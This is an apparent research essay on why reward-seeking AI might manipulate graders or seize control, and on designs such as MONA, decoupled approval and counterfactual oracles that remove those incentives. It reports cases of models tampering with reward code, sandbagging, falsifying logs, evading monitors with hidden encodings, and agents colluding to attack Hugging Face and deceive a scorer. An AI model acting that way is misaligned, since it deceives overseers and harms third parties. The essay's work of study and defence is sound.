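A system that wants reward for every run of the same model has much more to gain from control. Suppose one action would lower the reward in its own episode by 0.5 but has a 2% chance of giving it control of the register for the next thousand episodes. Control would raise the reward in each of them from 0.9 to 1. The expected benefit to the later episodes is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2, which is more than the 0.5 lost, so this system should take the action, while a system that cares only about its own episode should not.

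Concern could spread beyond the episode for several reasons. Redwood Research notes that caring about one's own episode and caring about all episodes are very similar preferences, so a system could easily move from one to the other. A model may also think of itself as all the runs that share its weights, much as people use one name for all those runs. If episodes never affect each other in training, a system that cares about all of them behaves just like one that cares only about its own, so training does little to favour either.

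When episodes affect each other, training would discourage a model from caring about reward beyond the current episode. The model that developers train to admit its cheating, for example, may hide the trick if it wants high rewards in future episodes, because admitting it would let the developers fix the weakness. It then loses reward for answering dishonestly, and training weakens whatever led it to hide the trick. A sufficiently cunning system could protect its wider goal by answering honestly until training ended. But Redwood Research thinks this would be harder for a system that wants reward in later episodes than for one with a remote long-term goal, because the first would face more temptation during training.

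Mallen also expects systems that care only about the current episode to follow causal decision theory, which judges each action by what it causes. Suppose each of two copies can give up 0.1 of its own reward to raise the other's by 0.5. If both did it, each would gain 0.4. But each copy's sacrifice lowers its own reward and raises only the other's, so neither makes it. Redwood Research argues that training would remove a willingness to make such sacrifices, since each sacrifice would lower the reward that reinforces the current action. For the same reason, one reward-seeker would report another's misconduct if doing so earned it a reward.

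Selfish systems can still cooperate if cooperation benefits each of them. Suppose a takeover needs small favours from systems in a hundred different episodes. A system that gains nothing from doing its favour has no reason to do it, even if the takeover would benefit the others. Someone could give it a reason by promising to reward every participant.

### Offers from other people and other AIs

If a system can be satisfied with few resources, someone other than the people running it can also win its help with few resources. Redwood Research describes a case in which most copies of an AI want only their own reward, but an occasional copy has larger ambitions and promises to reward the others if they help it take power. The others might believe the promise if the takeover looked feasible, because keeping it would use almost none of the winner's resources.

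The strength of the offer depends partly on how much reward the developers already provide. A system guaranteed a reward of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1 can gain at most 0.01 by changing sides. If changing sides means losing the developers' reward, the chance that the new patron will win and pay has to be above 99%. But if the system can help the patron secretly and keep both rewards, even a small chance of payment is enough, as long as its current reward is below the maximum.

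How believable the promise is also depends on who makes it. By Mallen's own account, a reward-seeker that follows causal decision theory would break a promise that nothing forced it to keep, so it should expect other reward-seekers to do the same. A government or a company with a reputation to protect might be more believable.

Someone can make the AI an offer without any earlier contact with it. Redwood Research considers a rival nation that says it will reward helpful actions long after they happen, or will run many simulations of the AI in which those actions earn high reward. Developers control the rewards they give now, but they can't stop distant people from making competing offers. An AI that responded to these offers could undermine its developers even if it had no long-term ambition.

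Training on immediate rewards gives some reason to doubt that an AI would respond to offers of reward in the distant future. But such offers might matter most when the immediate reward is nearly the same whatever the AI does. The AI's response also depends on exactly what it wants. An AI that wants a high number in the update that reinforces its present action gains nothing from an unrelated number somewhere else ten years later.

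### When force is the more reliable course

Redwood Research uses the term "outcome enforcement" for a very capable score-seeker taking control to secure even a modest reward. It might do this because people could forget to give the reward, change their minds or lose power to somebody with different plans. If an AI has a 94% chance of getting its reward by cooperating, it has no reason to attempt a takeover with a 60% chance of success. It does have a reason if the takeover's chance of success rises to 99%, even though the reward is the same size.

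Mallen has some doubts that this would require control of the entire world. How much control a system needs depends on who could interfere before its score becomes final. For a coding task that ends in ten minutes, control of one server might be enough, because nobody outside the building could react in time. If the score can be revised for a year, the company's staff, its electricity supplier, the courts and the government could all interfere.

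A system might also start with something smaller, such as secretly running copies of itself where nobody can monitor them. But a copy that expected no monitoring would probably expect no training either, and so no reward, which makes it unclear why it would help the system that launched it. Mallen thinks that a capable system could find a way around this problem, and that unmonitored copies reasoning at length might develop more ambitious aims.

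The developers' decisions can bring the crossing point nearer. In Cotra's story, they repeatedly catch Alex misbehaving and train against whatever they find. Alex gets better at avoiding detection, which raises its chance of a successful takeover. Each round of punishment also gives it less reason to expect that cooperating will earn it the reward it wants.

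## Preferences for approval that give no reason to influence the evaluator

A system can care about a person's approval without trying to cause it. Suppose a model can send one of two answers about treating a burn. The plain answer says to cool it under running water. The manipulative answer gives worse advice, then adds that every other rater gave it top marks and that the company investigates raters who disagree. The rater would give the plain answer 7 out of 10, but the manipulative answer would frighten her into giving it 9. If somebody had asked her that morning whether the model should send a message like the manipulative one, she would have given it 3.

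| Answer | Rating she gives after reading it | Rating she would have given that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 | 7 |
| Manipulative | 9 | 3 |

A system that chooses the answer with the highest expected actual rating sends the manipulative one, because it expects frightening the rater to raise the rating she gives. If the system instead chooses the answer she would have rated highest that morning, it still cares about her approval but has no reason to frighten her, so it sends the plain answer.

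The morning's rater settled her standards before the model chose, so nothing the model does can change them. Suppose a bribe would raise the actual rating to 10. The first system gains a point by paying it. For the second, paying the bribe is just another possible action, and one the morning's rater would have marked very low. Like the wish not to lie in one's next sentence, the second system's preference is about the act itself, and the system satisfies it by how it acts.

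A fixed judge could still approve of seeking influence. If the morning's rater would have given the highest rating to taking over a power station, the second system would take it over. The preference itself gives the system no reason to gain control of anyone, so whether it seeks control depends on what the judge would approve of.

### Following the arrows

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out what an agent could gain by influencing something. A square stands for a decision, a diamond for what the agent tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that can vary. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can further its goal by influencing something only if a path of arrows, solid or dotted, leads from a decision to that thing and then to a diamond.

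For the two systems, the important arrows are:

- actual rating: answer → rater's state of mind → rating
- fixed judge: answer → verdict ← rater's standards that morning

The second diagram has no arrow from the answer to the rater's standards, so the system has no reason to try to change them. The test can only rule out such reasons. A path through the rater's state of mind means that manipulating her might help the system, but it wouldn't help if she ignored flattery and threats.

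Another rule is that if something affects the diamond only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. Everitt and colleagues note that this can be harmful, since an agent eager to learn what its user wants might interrogate the user by force.

Removing an agent's reason to influence people also doesn't stop it from influencing them by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. Its method credits an agent only with effects that don't pass through the delicate part. A video recommender would then gain nothing by making its users' tastes more predictable, but its videos could still change those tastes. The method is safe only if unintended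 changes are rarely harmful. The paper compares a system that meets this condition to a puzzle box, which opens when you press the right spots but stays shut if you use it as a mallet.

### Changing the rule or changing the evidence

A reward function is a rule that turns information about the world into a reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with its inputs. An intruder who rewrites the scoring program, or overwrites the number it produces, tampers with the function. Cohen's agent tampers with the inputs when it holds a piece of paper in front of the camera, because the rule for reading digits stays the same. Frightening a human rater into marking generously changes the rule she applies, while hiding a mistake from her changes the evidence she applies it to.

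Their example is a simulated board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. One tile sets the value of each rock and another sets the value of each diamond, and the agent can switch either value between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by making both worth +1 and collecting everything. In another version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

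*Current-reward-function optimization* removes the reason to change the rule. The agent uses the reward function in force now to evaluate everything a plan would lead to, including events after the function has changed. If Θ_*t* stands for the function's settings at time *t* and S_*t* for the state of the world, an agent choosing at time *k* maximises

Σ R(S_*t*; Θ_*k*) instead of Σ R(S_*t*; Θ_*t*), summing over later times *t*.

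Suppose the board holds one diamond and three rocks, and the present reward function gives 1 for a diamond and 0 for a rock. An agent that rewrote the function to reward rocks could get 3 under the new function. Under the present function, that plan is worth 0 and collecting the diamond is worth 1, so the agent collects the diamond. The present function plays the same role here as the morning's rater, and the agent's action can no longer affect its reward by changing the later reward function.

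In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment on a similar board, where the agent could change the rule by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collected more reward. An agent that used the current reward function left the rule alone and did much better at collecting diamonds.

The agent may still want to protect its present reward function. Suppose the function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and a user on the board will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it would always follow the present function, even though its later choices will follow whatever function is in force at the time. This variant has no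 reason to avoid the user, and in their example it ends up collecting diamonds. It also has no reason to guard the function against accidents.

These results depend on assumptions, such as that other people cannot read the reward function. If they can, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The agent also still has a reason to tamper with the inputs, because the current function rewards fake diamonds as much as real ones. Designers could instead base the reward on the agent's beliefs about how many diamonds there are, since an agent that taped up the pictures knows they are fake. But they would then have to read those beliefs from the agent's internals, and the way it encodes them may change as it learns.

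Even if all this works, the agent still has an outcome goal, which is to have diamonds in the goal area. A sufficiently capable version might try to acquire a mine to get more of them. Current-reward-function optimization removes a reason to influence the scoring rule, but it leaves the ordinary reasons for influencing everything else.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed building agents that have no goal like collecting diamonds. He imagined an AI called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano wants to ensure that Arthur's action cannot affect its own rating by changing Hugh.

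He illustrated the difference with an action X that would raise all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2. Hugh always rates another action, Y, 0.1 higher than X. If Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6, then after X he would give them 0.7 and 0.8. A system that wants a high actual rating compares the 0.7 it would get for X with the 0.6 it would get for Y, and chooses X. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions, so Arthur chooses Y whether the ratings come from Hugh before X or after it.

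Manipulation can also reverse the order of Hugh's ratings, which causes trouble if Arthur learns by predicting what Hugh will later say. Suppose Hugh is the rater in the burn example, and that once manipulated he would give the plain answer 4 and the manipulative one 9. If Arthur expects to manipulate him with probability *p*, its estimates are:

- plain answer: 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 7 − 3*p*
- manipulative answer: 3(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = 3 + 6*p*

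When *p* is above 4/9, the manipulative answer has the higher estimate. Arthur's expectation that it will manipulate Hugh could therefore be self-fulfilling. To prevent this, Christiano proposed defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened, and making each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control.

The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh. If it plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hoped to limit this problem by improving the overseer along with the agent, partly with the agent's help. He also expected mistakes to be milder than with a badly chosen goal. For example, if Hugh were apathetic and barely looked at the proposals, Arthur would be a half-hearted assistant but wouldn't fight to keep him apathetic.

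Christiano supported the design with arguments and imagined cases. Other researchers later tested training methods that build on it.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster can influence its score through the people who read its forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cut this path with a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, software hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. They call this an erasure. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before anybody reads the answer. Its reward is

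R = I × S(F, *o*),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S measures how close the answer *o* came to the true value F. Hudson's joint scoring rules set forecasters against each other, whereas this design pays a single forecaster only when its forecast can't affect anyone.

The intensive-care example shows why such a forecast can be useful. If nobody reads it, the patients get no extra care and 90% die, so the oracle answers 90%. On most days the staff read it and give extra care, and only 20% of patients die. The forecast is badly wrong on those days, but the oracle is not penalized for the error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that warnings about risks should be self-negating in this way.

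Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 imaginary companies. Each company made a fixed profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. A forecaster aiming for accurate public forecasts would have said 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict the profits companies made when nobody saw its forecast, and its error on these fell to zero. As the design implies, its error on public forecasts stayed above zero.

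Real erasures can kill patients. If the hospital hides one forecast in a hundred, about 100 of 10,000 such patients miss the extra care, and 70 of them die who would otherwise have lived. The oracle also learns nothing from the other 9,900. Staff mustn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. This saves the 70 patients, but the forecast depends on how accurately the oracle models an erasure.

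The automatic scorer must also be secure, and the questions must have answers it can check. For example, asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

Counterfactuals can be useful for other tasks too. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Because serving drinks earns reward, the robot gives everybody a wristband. The designers can instead reward it for serving people who *would* have had a wristband if it had checked every ID. The robot can't change who those people are. But this reward won't make the robot follow the staff's decisions if they want to use real wristbands to control who gets a drink. A fixed judge has the same drawback, because preventing people from corrupting it later also prevents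 them from correcting it.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

In ordinary training, an action that corrupts its own rating is reinforced by the corrupted rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to stop an action from influencing its own rating. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the training update uses only the rated one.

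Suppose the supervisor would honestly rate the plain answer 7 and the manipulative answer 3, but sending the manipulative answer adds 6 points to the supervisor's next rating. Suppose also that the model currently picks the two answers equally often. In ordinary training, the plain answer gets 7 and the manipulative answer gets 3 + 6 = 9, so training favours manipulation. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor's rating is 6 points too high half the time, whichever answer is being rated. The plain answer then averages 7 + 3 = 10 and the manipulative answer averages 3 + 3 = 6, which is the same 4-point gap as in the honest ratings.

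The proofs assume that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because an action might raise only the ratings of actions like itself. Suppose the 6 points go only to manipulative answers, and the model sends such answers with probability *p*. The plain answer then averages 7 and the manipulative one 3 + 6*p*, which is higher if *p* is above 2/3. Training would make manipulation more common if *p* started above that threshold and rarer if it started below. They suggest, without proving it, that decoupling may still work when such actions are unlikely enough.

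Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent gathers apples. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. They compared policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, with Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is. The average return in the table is based on the apples' true value.

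| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

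The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Much of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval-trained agents considered only the rating of their next action. They tampered when they came across a block but didn't go looking for one. The detector failed because the agent evaded it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

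The approval in these tests came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would have to rate actions about as accurately as that network, even though nobody ever sees the results of those actions. Training also took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate by hand.

### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, concentrate on tampering that takes several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to prepare a trick now and profit later. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), strengthens each action only according to

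immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action.

The agent looks only one step ahead, like a system that seeks return on a single action, so it does not choose an action for the later rewards it could bring about through later states. The overseer can look further ahead and approve of steps that seem useful for the future.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose thorough tests would earn 0.9 now and lead to 0.6 for the code, while trivially easy tests would earn 0.8 now and lead to 1.0. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours the easy tests, by 1.8 to 1.5. MONA favours the thorough tests because it counts only what the tests earn now. In the actual experiment, ordinary training did produce simple tests and high measured rewards, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers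 had held back. MONA produced lower measured rewards and better code.

In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more harshly than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

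A simpler test used a simulated board where an agent gets a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the run after it detects one box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could collect the reward twice, but the agent that looked one step ahead didn't.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what the action leads to. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back. The tone of the summary affected the frozen copy's decisions, and so it raised the approval.

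MONA doesn't protect the overseer from manipulation within a single step. If the overseer is the frightened rater, the manipulative answer still gets 9 and the plain answer 7, so MONA favours the manipulative one. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the incentive to control the present approval. Designers could combine the two ideas by taking the approval from a judge whom the answer can't affect.

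MONA also limits a system's abilities. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so it would have been hard to teach with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still detect and correct their tricks.

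### Can anyone supply the fixed judge?

The morning's rater gave the manipulative answer a 3 because she understood what it would do. If she had seen only a piece of convincing but wrong advice, she might have given it a 9. A system that searches millions of answers for the one she would rate highest will tend to find answers whose flaws she would miss. It then has a reason to choose answers that would mislead her, even though it has no reason to bribe her or break into the database.

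Christiano replies that the judge needs to be more capable than the process that proposes the actions, and can use AI assistance to become so. He also wanted the agent to take only internal steps that Hugh would approve of, which would rule out looking for flaws in Hugh's judgement. This helps only if Hugh can tell what the steps are for. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines an AI that, while inventing new nanotechnology, considers a plan in terms its supervisor doesn't understand. A judge who doesn't understand a plan can either reject it, losing any benefit it would have brought, or guess whether it is good.

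Speed is another difficulty. Byrnes notes that a person going about their day considers several plans a second, which makes millions a year. No human could judge that many for an AI, so a learned imitation of the human has to do it, and the imitation may judge plans differently from the human. It learns from people's ratings, so if some of those people were manipulated, it may learn to give the manipulative answer 9. Even honest ratings fit two hypotheses, as in Cohen's example of the box and the camera. One is that the ratings show what the judge thinks, and the other is that they show whatever somebody types in.

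Trainers can get cleaner ratings by asking a person to rate an action before the agent carries it out. Uesato and colleagues describe this arrangement but consider it impractical, because the agent has to wait for a rating at every step. The description of the action could also mislead the person, so their blind spots would still be a problem.

If the system wants the imitation's output to be high, it has an outcome goal about a number on a machine, and overwriting that number would satisfy that goal. If it instead uses the current imitation to evaluate plans, a plan to overwrite the imitation will usually score low. Byrnes thinks people sometimes evaluate plans in this second way. A man who is proud of his honesty because someone he admires values honesty may refuse to trick her into thinking him honest, even if he is sure the trick would work, because he imagines her judging the plan now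 and being appalled. Byrnes offers this as evidence that a mind can work this way, but says he doesn't yet know how to use it to build a safe AI.

A more basic objection is that these methods change what training rewards, which may not be what the trained system wants. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA-trained model could still use multi-step tricks if it picked up the inclination elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether a system that had no chance to tamper during training would tamper later. The experiments do show that changing the incentives can change behaviour. In the coding test, models tried the multi-step trick under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

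When nobody can manipulate the rater, training can't favour a system that follows the fixed judge over one that wants a high actual rating, because both give the same plain answer. Training can favour the first system only when manipulation would raise the actual rating but the training update doesn't reward it. Decoupled approval creates such cases, as long as tampering raises the ratings of all actions by about the same amount.

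## Whether trained language models act on their graders

Suppose a company asks a model to write a program that sorts lists, and scores the program with tests the model can't see. The model might reason that the tests probably include an empty list, and add code to handle one because it expects that to score well. Or it might find the tests and edit them so that every program passes.

Reports about models and their graders often conflate three findings: that a model reasons about its grader, that it adapts its work to what it thinks the grader rewards, and that it acts to change the grader or the score. Only the third shows the pull that the hopeful argument rules out. A system that follows the morning's rater, for example, reasons about her standards and adapts its answers to them, but it has no reason to frighten or bribe her.

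### Reasoning about the grader

In March 2026 OpenAI published Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya's study of "metagaming", a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its task, such as when it reasons about whether a hidden test will catch a shortcut.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya read the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model at several checkpoints (copies saved during training). They focused on a period of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to make the model more capable. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of engineering skill, that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds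 of test.

In one test, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer thinking. Incentives also made a difference. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased over training when the researchers told it that a score above some threshold would block its release, but not when they told it that a score *below* the threshold would.

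Safety training had very different effects on different tests.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model claim to have finished an impossible coding task? | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Does it underperform on purpose when a high score would block release? | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
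| Does it falsify logs to avoid a penalty? | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The log test looks like a success, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

More reasoning about graders didn't always mean worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers, it considered more and more theories about what would earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task, stayed very rare throughout this stretch of training. Metagaming was also rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

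One critic objected that the definition of metagaming relies on a distinction only the author of a task can see. Two people could send a model the same task, one hoping it will ignore how they grade it and the other expecting it to work out what a good grade requires. The model sees only the text, so to decide whether to think about grading, it has to work out what the author wanted, which already counts as metagaming. In one published transcript, the model was asked whether a piece of text was part of a process by which developers oversee the model. The critic thought that reasoning about who had written the question, and why, was a sensible way to answer.

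Schoen replied that many cases are clearer than this, such as a model deciding not to cheat because a monitor might notice. He agreed that the concept was loose and said the study had described metagaming as harmless in itself.

I think the objection holds for the percentages, since a test full of puzzling questions will produce a lot of reasoning about whoever wrote it, but not for the clear cases. Even in those cases, a model that refrains from cheating because of a monitor hasn't done anything to the monitor.

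A model may also be aware of grading without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a monitor that reads the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### Adapting to what the grader rewards

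Researchers can test whether a model's thoughts about a grader affect its behaviour by changing those thoughts and checking whether the behaviour changes. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026).

The researchers had a language model write thousands of fake news articles, memos, papers and other documents. One set describes a world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second set swaps the preferences. The researchers train one copy of a model on each set, using about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per copy, and then ask both copies to write code. If the model tries to satisfy its grader, each copy will use the style that the grader prefers in its documents, whereas if it tries to satisfy users, each copy will use the style that users prefer.

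The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models tend to recognise this as a test. One model wrote that it would side with the users because graders would reward that. Changing only the model's belief about the grader didn't work either, because a model that learns its grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style.

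The team checked the method on three models it had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

It then used documents about honesty. In this test, the model has promised something to a supervisor and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often two checkpoints of o3 without safety training broke the promise.

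| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Documents say the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both checkpoints were more likely to break the promise when they thought the grader rewarded finishing. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking it were about 68 times higher in that case, and the early checkpoint's were about twice as high.

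The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same rate before it read any of the documents, so the 87% doesn't mean that they corrupted an honest model. The documents that said the grader rewarded honesty had a larger effect. After reading them, the model kept its promise nine times out of ten, even though they also said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more salient to the model. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

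The same trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, o3 became more likely during training to follow the grader's preference when it conflicted with users, leaders or an invented European law, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, o3's choices between them changed comparatively little.

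Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to its grader. The researchers tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, that others had trained to reward-hack. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in the unmodified model and by 86 points in the reward-hacking versions.

When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

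In these experiments, a model does what it thinks the grader wants, but the results don't show whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The study's broad definition covers both motives, and either would lead a model to break the promise when it thought the grader rewarded finishing.

Some people hoped that a blunter test could distinguish a schemer with long-term plans from a model that wants immediate reward. In one example, a user asked o3 for an odd number, while attached data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint gave an even number. In later variations, it sometimes followed the hint even after researchers warned it that people would review its reasoning. A commenter argued that a schemer wouldn't give itself away so easily, so the model must want the immediate reward. Schoen replied that a schemer might expect the company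 to release it anyway, since this much misbehaviour rarely stops a release. The model's reasoning was also so convoluted that it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff.

Some models search for information about their grader. In the tests that the Apollo and OpenAI researchers designed to detect reward-seeking, both o3 checkpoints searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of samples. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the model had used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. I count these cases as adaptation because, like a student who steals the mark scheme, the models sought information that could improve their scores without tampering with the grader or the recorded scores.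 But the cases show that a model may act on its surroundings to improve its score.

### Changing the score in experiments

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. They trained it on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery about politics. They then gave it a task outside that training, in which it had access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests that might have exposed the change. A version without the earlier training never tampered with the code in 100,000 attempts.

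Marcus Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest. Unlike Denison's model, which changed how a number was calculated, these chatbots influenced the simulated users who gave the feedback.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let models grade themselves, which made changing the score as easy as possible. Their theoretical argument supposes that one action always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. Taking the honest action now loses at least 1 − *r* on average, and nothing later can make up for the loss, because the other action also earns the maximum at every later step. A model that can give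 itself a 1 should therefore always do so, whatever it has written.

They tested this with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. There were three arrangements:

- an outside measure of quality set the reward, and the model gave no grade;
- the model graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward;
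- the model graded itself, and its own grade was the reward.

When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed at around 0.05. With an outside grader, quality was about 0.20. The more informative comparison is within self-grading, where models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 when their grades counted toward the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So more than half of the inflation occurred without any reward for it, and control over the reward added roughly 0.37.

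Grade inflation was much smaller on film reviews, where there is a clear right answer. Mistral kept getting about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do the task and cheat at the same time.

These models did change their scores, but the experimenters had given them the means to do so. Training strengthened whatever behavior produced high grades, much as it strengthens useful paddle movements in a program that learns Pong, and the models didn't need any concept of reward to learn to change their scores. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might leave their scores alone or change them more subtly.

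*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* recounts later work in which training models on obvious reward hacks made them behave worse on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly prevent this by explicitly permitting the hacks during training, so that the model isn't learning to defy its instructions. The paper also describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This goes beyond adaptation, since the aim was to control what a possible checker would believe.

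### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case took place in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were models that work through long tasks on their own, using tools. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Hundreds of them instead attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

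OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

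Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents soon found a shortcut that produced the right answer to any task, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the answer the wrong way.

They therefore tried to deceive this scorer. Some tried to substitute easier practice programs, others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and others looked for ways to interfere with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

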